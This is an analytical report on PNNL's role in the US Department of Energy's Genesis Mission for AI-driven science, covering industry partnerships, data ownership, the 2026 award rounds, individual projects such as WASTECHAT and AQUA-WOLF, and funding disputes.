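In early 2026, DOE set up the Genesis Mission Consortium as a single point of contact for companies and other members. The non-profit RTI International runs the consortium through TechWerx, which it operates for DOE. The consortium matches partners, publicises funding calls and handles agreements. Its working groups cover AI models, data standards, computing and robotics. Universities have been able to join since July.

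Members had pledged more than $800 million by then, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). Some of this may be goods or services instead of money. Google, for example, promised $40 million in cloud credits and language-model tokens.

In-kind contributions are hard to value because the company sets the price. If Google counts its tokens at list price, supplying them may cost it far less than $40 million. Credits also cover only computing. In the battery project, they could have paid for the 80 hours of screening but not for the chemists or furnaces that PNNL needed over the following months.

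### What companies do at PNNL

At least five companies have worked with PNNL on projects related to the mission or close to its aims. Some of the public commitments are firmer than others.

| Company | Work with PNNL | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Ginkgo Bioworks | Robotic laboratories for microbes | Signed contracts for AMP2 and M2PC |
| Microsoft | Battery materials and nuclear chemistry | Signed multi-year agreement; further growth is an expectation |
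| OpenAI | Agents that draft environmental reviews | A year of joint work; a promise of continued support |
| Amazon | AI tools for the power grid | Partnership announced in July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Simulated cyber attacks | A joint experiment |

Microsoft's agreement with PNNL dates from January 2024, before the Genesis Mission began. In February 2026, Microsoft listed PNNL among the existing partnerships it "expects to grow" because of the mission.

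PNNL has since used Microsoft's cloud for nuclear forensics, the work of tracing a nuclear explosion to its source. Chemists dissolve the debris in acid to separate its elements, and must choose which separations to try first. The team used AI and simulation to calculate how tightly different ions bind to the molecules around them, which helps with that choice. The calculations used 230 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, according to PNNL's *Scientists Investigate Use of AI to Speed Analysis of Nuclear Materials* (2025). Nic Uhnak, who led the modelling study, called it "a baby step". The study did not measure time saved in the laboratory.

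The OpenAI project has more supporting evidence. Federal agencies often have to write an environmental impact statement before they approve a power line or data centre. OpenAI, PNNL and 19 specialists used published statements to build a test of 102 drafting tasks. According to OpenAI (2026), the specialists found that coding agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time.

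A 15% saving in drafting would not cut approval times "from months to weeks", which OpenAI expects to happen eventually. The test was also easier than real work because the agents received the relevant documents. OpenAI warns that models may not detect outdated sources. PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) also stresses that the agents still need human oversight. The wider permitting project began as a pilot for DOE's Office of Policy, so it is better seen as related to the Genesis Mission than as part of it.

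The Amazon partnership explicitly supports the mission. PNNL (2026) wants tools that sort grid data and turn it into information people can use to make decisions. PNNL researchers also worked with Anthropic, using the AI model Claude to imitate attacks on a simulated water treatment plant, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

### Who owns the results and who may use the data

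The battery project shows how complicated ownership can become. The training data came from the Materials Project, a public database that DOE funds. Microsoft trained the model and paid for PNNL's experiments, some of which used the government's EMSL. The paper mentions two provisional patents but does not name their owner. Six of its authors worked for Microsoft, which was selling the platform they used, though the paper does include the weak conductivity figures.

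The executive order requires DOE to set clear policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, including for inventions that come from AI-directed experiments. DOE does not appear to have published one rule for every partner. DOE's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612*, which seems to belong to the mission's first funding round, has a separate section on intellectual property. An "other transaction" (OT) agreement gives an agency more freedom to negotiate such terms than an ordinary grant does, so two companies could end up with different rights to similar results.

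Rules on data can also vary by project. The *FFDG Prime Contract* for Fermilab, a DOE physics laboratory near Chicago, has one clause for open data and another for proprietary data. The proprietary-data clause can protect data for up to five years, or longer if DOE agrees. PNNL's terms may differ.

Anyone can train a model on data that a laboratory has published without restrictions, and there is a good argument for allowing this. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* points out that Brookhaven started the collection that became the Protein Data Bank, which Google DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning model of protein structures. The argument is weaker for unpublished data, because a company with private access would gain an advantage over its competitors from taxpayer-funded work.

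Questions to a model can be sensitive too. A chemist who asks a company's model why three recipes failed reveals three unpublished failures, and whether the company may keep them for training depends on the contract. DOE's December announcement included no rule on training. According to FedScoop, the consortium's working groups will handle data governance. DOE describes these groups as "member-driven", so companies will probably help shape the rules for their own access.

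To avoid dependence on one supplier, DOE says that products for the mission must be "architecture-agnostic", meaning not tied to one company's technology. The cloud interface that PNNL helps design serves the same purpose. The battery screening would have been fairly easy to move to another cloud, because the team packaged its models and physics software in Docker containers, which other clouds can also run. Free credits can increase dependence, since a team that builds its tools around one company's services may have to pay full price or rebuild the tools when the credits run out.

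Hardware is harder to replace than software. Ginkgo will supply M2PC's robotic carts, which PNNL cannot copy to another supplier as it could a software container. If Ginkgo raised its prices or stopped making spare parts, the laboratory would have few alternatives.

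## The awards of July and October 2026 and the money behind them

On 17 March 2026, DOE opened a competition for Genesis Mission research projects, with $293.76 million from its 2026 and earlier budgets. Teams could apply to use AI on 21 topics, 17 of them based on the mission's national challenges, according to the copy of the call in Grantable's *The Genesis Mission*.

### Two sizes of award

A Phase I award pays for a short trial of an idea, and a Phase II award pays to develop an idea that already looks promising. The amounts below are from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*.

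| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $500,000 to $750,000 | $6 million to $15 million |
| Length | Nine months | Three years |
| Team | At least two of these: a national laboratory, a company, a university or non-profit | At least one laboratory and one company |

In most of the call, DOE described a Phase II award as three to five times the size of a Phase I award, or $3.75 million at most. In April it added "per year" throughout, according to slides titled Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026). That change makes the figures agree. A team with $500,000 for nine months spends about $667,000 a year, and three times that rate for three years is $6 million. A team with $750,000 spends $1 million a year, and five times that rate for three years is $15 million.

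DOE selects winning teams only for negotiation, and it can withdraw a selection for any reason before it issues the award, according to DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The risk of losing the money is probably smaller for PNNL than for a university, because DOE pays its laboratories through their existing contracts. A PNNL-led project may still have to wait for its partners' agreements.

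### PNNL's 42 projects

DOE received more than 5,000 applications, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Department of Energy’s New AI-for-Science ‘Genesis Mission’ Awards Funding to 5 UT*. On 22 July it selected 278, or about one in 18. PNNL leads 16 of them and contributes to 26 more.

National laboratories lead 87 of the projects, and PNNL leads 18% of those. Oak Ridge leads nine, according to its *Department of Energy selects ORNL to lead nine Genesis Mission projects*, and Sandia leads six, according to Sandia Lab News (2026).

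The number of projects is a poor measure of funding, though. *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Idaho National Laboratory leads Prometheus, a $60 million Phase II project to halve the time and operating cost of nuclear reactors. That is at least five times the total of PNNL's 16 awards. World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* lists four national laboratories in the project, not including PNNL.

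PNNL published a one-line description of each project it leads. They fall into these groups.

| Subject | Number | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy and waste | 3 | Molten salt reactors; underground uranium recovery; waste cleanup |
| Other underground energy | 2 | Geothermal systems; fractures in oil and gas reservoirs |
| Water and weather | 3 | Clouds and rain; seasonal forecasts; water for energy systems |
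| Grid, machines and manufacturing | 3 | Power system planning; turbomachinery; fuel cells |
| Biology | 1 | Reactors that grow algae |
| Computing and instruments | 4 | Quantum computers; microelectronics; automated computing workflows; AI inside physics experiments |

In February, PNNL highlighted biotechnology, the grid and weapons materials, but only two of the July projects, on algae and power system planning, are in those fields. The difference may reflect how DOE set up the competition rather than a change in PNNL's priorities. Six DOE offices for science, energy and cleanup ran it, and NNSA, which manages the weapons programs, was not among them. DOE also divided its 21 topics into smaller focus areas and let each institution lead only one application in each area, so PNNL could not have won its 16 awards in a single specialty.

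The July projects are also much smaller than OPAL, which connects four laboratories, and the grid platform, which connects nine. PNNL spends about $275,000 a year per employee, so a Phase I award would cover two to four people for nine months, before subtracting the partners' share.

Water and weather are prominent among the 26 projects that PNNL joins. DOE's biological and environmental research programme selected 58 projects, according to the DOE Office of Science's *The Genesis Mission* (2026). Of these, PNNL leads three and joins 17, and 14 of those 20 are about clouds, rivers or forecasts. DOE treats these as energy research because dams and power stations need water.

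The programme names the partners in PNNL's three projects. Kyle Pressel's team is working with Michigan Technological University and the University of Notre Dame on the turbulence that helps clouds produce rain. Xingyuan Chen is working with the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign on predicting water supplies, and Shixuan Zhang is working with Texas State University on seasonal forecasts.

PNNL also joins a University at Buffalo project that will design viruses to control communities of anaerobic microbes. AMP2 would suit that work well, though DOE does not mention it in the summary.

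The Department of Energy (2026) lists a lead investigator and a title for each of the four projects below, but no partners. The competition's rules require each project to include at least one company, university or non-profit. The titles are short, so the explanations describe how such systems usually work, and PNNL's designs may differ.

### Monitoring molten salt reactors

In many molten salt reactor designs, the fuel is part of a liquid salt at 600 to 700 °C. Splitting uranium atoms leaves other elements in the salt and tends to make it more corrosive, so operators need to track its chemistry. Laboratory analysis of a sample shows only what the salt was like when the sample was taken, some time earlier. Kent Detrick's project at PNNL is meant to monitor a reactor continuously with a digital twin that software updates from measurements.

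In a fluoride salt, the ratio between two forms of uranium, U⁴⁺ and U³⁺, is a good guide to how corrosive the salt is. An electrode in the salt gives a voltage that depends on this ratio:

E = E₀ + (RT/F) ln([U⁴⁺]/[U³⁺])

E is the voltage measured against a reference electrode, E₀ and R are constants, T is the absolute temperature, and F is the charge on a mole of electrons. At 650 °C, RT/F is about 0.08 volts, so a tenfold change in the ratio moves the voltage by only 0.18 volts. If the reference electrode drifts by 0.02 volts, a true ratio of 100 will look like about 129 or 78, depending on the direction of the drift.

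The project's title includes "Multi-Reference", so the team probably plans to use several reference electrodes. If two disagree, an operator knows that one is wrong but not which. With three, the operator can usually trust the two that agree, unless the heat makes them all drift together. The twin could also check the readings by predicting how fast the ratio should change.

DOE's title also refers to "autonomous" operations, in which software might correct the salt's chemistry by itself. PNNL describes only continuous monitoring, which is a more realistic aim for nine months.

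### Searching decades of waste records

Hanford's underground tanks hold about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste from plutonium production. Matt Asmussen's project, WASTECHAT, is meant to speed up the cleanup by combining decades of data and expert knowledge in one AI system. DOE's title describes it as a first tool towards a foundation model for the department's cleanup office.

Tools of this kind usually split old reports into short passages and search for those closest in meaning to a question. A language model then writes an answer from the passages and cites them. For example, an engineer who wants to turn liquid waste into a cement-like solid could ask whether anyone has tested a mixture with as much nitrate as theirs. A good answer might save them months of repeating an old experiment.

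Workers have pumped waste from one tank to another over the years, so a correct measurement from 1985 may describe liquid that is now somewhere else. The tool would need the history of transfers as well as the measurement, or it could give an engineer a wrong answer that cites an accurate record.

DOE spends more than $8 billion a year on cleaning up after weapons production, so even a 0.1% saving would be worth over $8 million a year, more than ten times the largest Phase I award. But nobody could reliably detect a saving that small in a nine-month trial.

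### Recovering uranium underground

Most American uranium producers now dissolve the uranium underground instead of digging up the ore. They pump water containing oxygen and carbon dioxide into porous sandstone, bring the solution up through other wells, remove the uranium, and send the water down again.

Operators cannot see where the water goes. If two layers of rock have the same thickness and hold the same amount of uranium, but water passes through one ten times as easily, that layer will take about 91% of the water. It will soon lose most of its uranium, and the operator will then be pumping most of the water through depleted rock while the other layer gets only 9%.

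Glenn Hammond's project at PNNL will build digital twins of such sites. A twin predicts how much uranium will reach each well, and software adjusts the twin's map of the rock until the predictions match the measurements. The operator can then try new pumping rates in the twin before using them at the site. AI is useful mainly for speed. If a physics simulation takes ten hours, an engineer can run about 70 in a month, but an AI model trained on those runs could test thousands of pumping plans in minutes.

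The weakness is that several maps of the rock can fit the same readings and lead to different advice. A cautious operator would choose rates that work reasonably well for all the likely maps, even if those rates are not the best for any single map. The rates also have to keep the solution from escaping into the surrounding groundwater, so the plan that yields the most uranium may be unacceptable.

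### Tuning quantum amplifiers

Many quantum computers store information in superconducting circuits called qubits, which work close to absolute zero. To read a qubit, the electronics send it a microwave pulse and measure how the pulse changes. The returning pulse is very weak, so it needs an amplifier that adds almost no noise. PNNL describes Christian Boutan's project, AQUA-WOLF, as helping to tune quantum computers, but the project's full title refers only to these amplifiers.

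Engineers express the noise as a temperature:

T = T₁ + T₂/G

T₁ is the noise of the first amplifier, T₂ is the noise of the next one, and G is the factor by which the first multiplies the signal's power. With T₁ at 0.3 kelvin, T₂ at 4 kelvin and G at 100, the total noise is 0.34 kelvin. If poor tuning reduces G to 10, the total rises to 0.7 kelvin. An equally reliable reading then takes about twice as long, which gives the qubit more time to lose its information. But raising G too far can make the amplifier unstable or leave it working over too narrow a range of frequencies.

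An amplifier with three settings and 100 possible values for each has a million combinations. At a tenth of a second per test, trying them all would take 28 hours, and the best combination may drift in the meantime. An AI program could use each result to choose the next test, much as BacterAI does with bacteria. Each test would take a fraction of a second, whereas Stone's plates have to incubate for two days. A closed loop should therefore be much easier with amplifiers than with microbes.

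### The October round

On 8 October, DOE announced 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million, an average of $13.25 million each, along with six more Phase I awards. Six universities, Fermilab, Berkeley Lab and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems lead at least nine of the 12 Phase II projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). DOE names only the leader for these nine, so PNNL could be a partner in some. DOE puts the first year's total at 297 projects, one more than the sum of its July and October announcements.

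None of the 12 teams had completed a Phase I project under this competition, because their applications were due on 19 May, two months before DOE chose the first Phase I teams. They still had to submit early results showing that AI had sped up or improved their work.

The April rules allow PNNL's 16 teams to apply for Phase II until 17 December. By then, a team that started work on the day of the July announcement would be just over halfway through its nine months, and one that had to wait for negotiations would be less far along. DOE will review each project before letting it compete for the larger Phase II award, so it may have to judge some projects on little evidence.

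Some of PNNL's projects may have more difficulty getting further funding. Those on fuel cells and algae reactors appear to fall in focus areas where the Department of Energy accepted no Phase II applications in fiscal 2026. As of April, it had not decided which areas to include in 2027. PNNL's geothermal team may have to show how its work differs from MAESTRO, a geothermal project that won one of the October awards and is led by the University of California, Irvine.

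### What counts as an improvement

Phase I teams must look for what DOE calls "AI advantage" by building a working research process that uses AI and measuring whether it could lead to a major gain. Possible measures listed in Grantable's copy of the call include better predictions, faster experiments, and performance that improves with more data or computing. Teams can also propose their own.

This flexibility makes sense because a uranium site and a quantum amplifier have little in common. But it also lets a team pick the measure that makes its AI look best, and it means DOE won't be able to combine the results to see whether science has become twice as productive.

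Zhang reported that Darío Gil gave Congress four other measures in December 2025: computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and whether scientists use them. None of these directly measures scientific results, so the Phase I evaluations matter more.

To test WASTECHAT fairly, researchers could give engineers a set of real questions and randomly decide which ones the engineers answer with the tool and which with their usual search. Specialists would then mark the answers without knowing which method produced them. The results below are invented.

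| | Usual search | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an answer | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Checking it against the records | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Total time | 70 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Wrong answers | 10% | 15% |

PNNL could truthfully report that the tool makes searching six times faster, even though the whole task is only twice as fast and the engineers make 50% more mistakes. In waste cleanup, one of those mistakes could easily cost more than the time saved is worth.

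Teams should compare AQUA-WOLF with an ordinary automatic search program, since almost any software would beat a person adjusting settings by hand. They should test Hammond's twin at a site whose data was not used to train it. Their evaluations should include the time spent building and training each system, and they should choose their measure before they see the results.

The teams evaluate their own work, and a Phase II award is worth 8 to 30 times as much as a Phase I award, so they have a strong financial reason to find an advantage. DOE could cheaply reduce the risk of bias by asking another laboratory to repeat one important test from each project that applies for Phase II.

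### Where the money comes from

DOE has paid for the mission from its existing budgets and from the July 2025 tax and spending act. That act gave DOE $150 million for scientific AI models, mostly for preparing data, in addition to NNSA's $115 million.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | More than $320 million | AI models, the shared platform and related research | Awards announced |
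| March 2026 | $293.76 million | The Phase I and Phase II competition | Teams selected in July and October |
| Fiscal 2027 request | $1.2 billion | DOE's AI and quantum office | Rejected by both chambers of Congress |
| Fiscal 2027 Senate draft | Up to about $467.8 million | Genesis work in three DOE offices | Not yet law |

The December figure of $320 million is from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). DOE had opened some of the competitions in 2024, before the mission existed, so not all of the money was for new activity.

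DOE seems to have promised more than $293.76 million in the competition. If every July selection except Prometheus is a Phase I project, those projects would cost between $139 million and $208 million. Prometheus and the October awards bring the total to between $361 million and $431 million. The most likely explanation is that DOE will pay for Phase II one year at a time. If only a third of the Phase II money is due in the first year, the total would be between $215 million and $285 million, which is within the $293.76 million. About $146 million would then depend on later budgets.

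Congress has not passed a budget for fiscal 2027. DOE and its laboratories are operating at 2026 levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*). PNNL's teams therefore have to finish their Phase II applications without knowing how much money DOE will have. The Senate's draft would provide about 39% of the requested amount, although the two figures cover different sets of offices.

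Other agencies have committed more than $5 billion, but part of the money announced so far also depends on Congress. AIP reported in July that the Department of Defense, for example, expected to provide over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027.

PNNL did not publish the value of its July awards. At the announced sizes, the 16 it leads would be worth $8 million to $12 million, including the partners' shares. That is at most 0.7% of the laboratory's annual spending. Even if PNNL received all the money for all 42 projects, it would get no more than $31.5 million, or 1.9% of annual spending. It also receives money for its work on ModCon, OPAL and other Genesis projects, but its total share does not appear to be public.

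### The charge of diverted funds

Reports in 2026 accused Gil's office of diverting research funds to the Genesis Mission. Gil rejected the accusation in an interview that Zhang published on 20 November. Three days later, Wilkinson quoted him as saying the mission was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having".

The answer depends partly on what counts as diverting. Suppose a programme has $100 million for research on clouds and reserves $10 million of it for projects that use AI. Cloud research still gets $100 million, so an official could say that the money still goes where Congress directed it. But scientists who don't use AI now compete for the remaining $90 million, and one who loses a grant could reasonably say that the money went to Genesis instead.

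The March competition fits this pattern. DOE paid for it from the current and earlier budgets of existing offices, and the biological and environmental programme chose projects in subjects it already funded. At Phase I sizes, the programme's 58 projects would cost $29 million to $44 million, some of it shared with other programmes. This is good evidence that AI projects received money that could have paid for other research, but it doesn't show that other grants shrank. That could be checked only if DOE published what each programme spent on research without AI before and after the mission began.

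At the December 2025 hearing, Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat from North Carolina, supported the mission but said the administration was undermining it with a proposed 7% cut to DOE's Office of Science, billions of dollars in cancelled grants and the firing of "world-class scientists".

PNNL has a lot at stake in both disputes because the Office of Science is its main sponsor. If the office moved money from long-running programmes into competitions, PNNL could win much of it back, judging by its July results. But nine-month awards are a poor substitute for steady funding when a laboratory has to keep specialists and maintain instruments for years. The July awards also would not make up for a large cut, since a 1% fall in PNNL's annual spending would be $16.6 million, more than the combined value of all 16 projects it leads.
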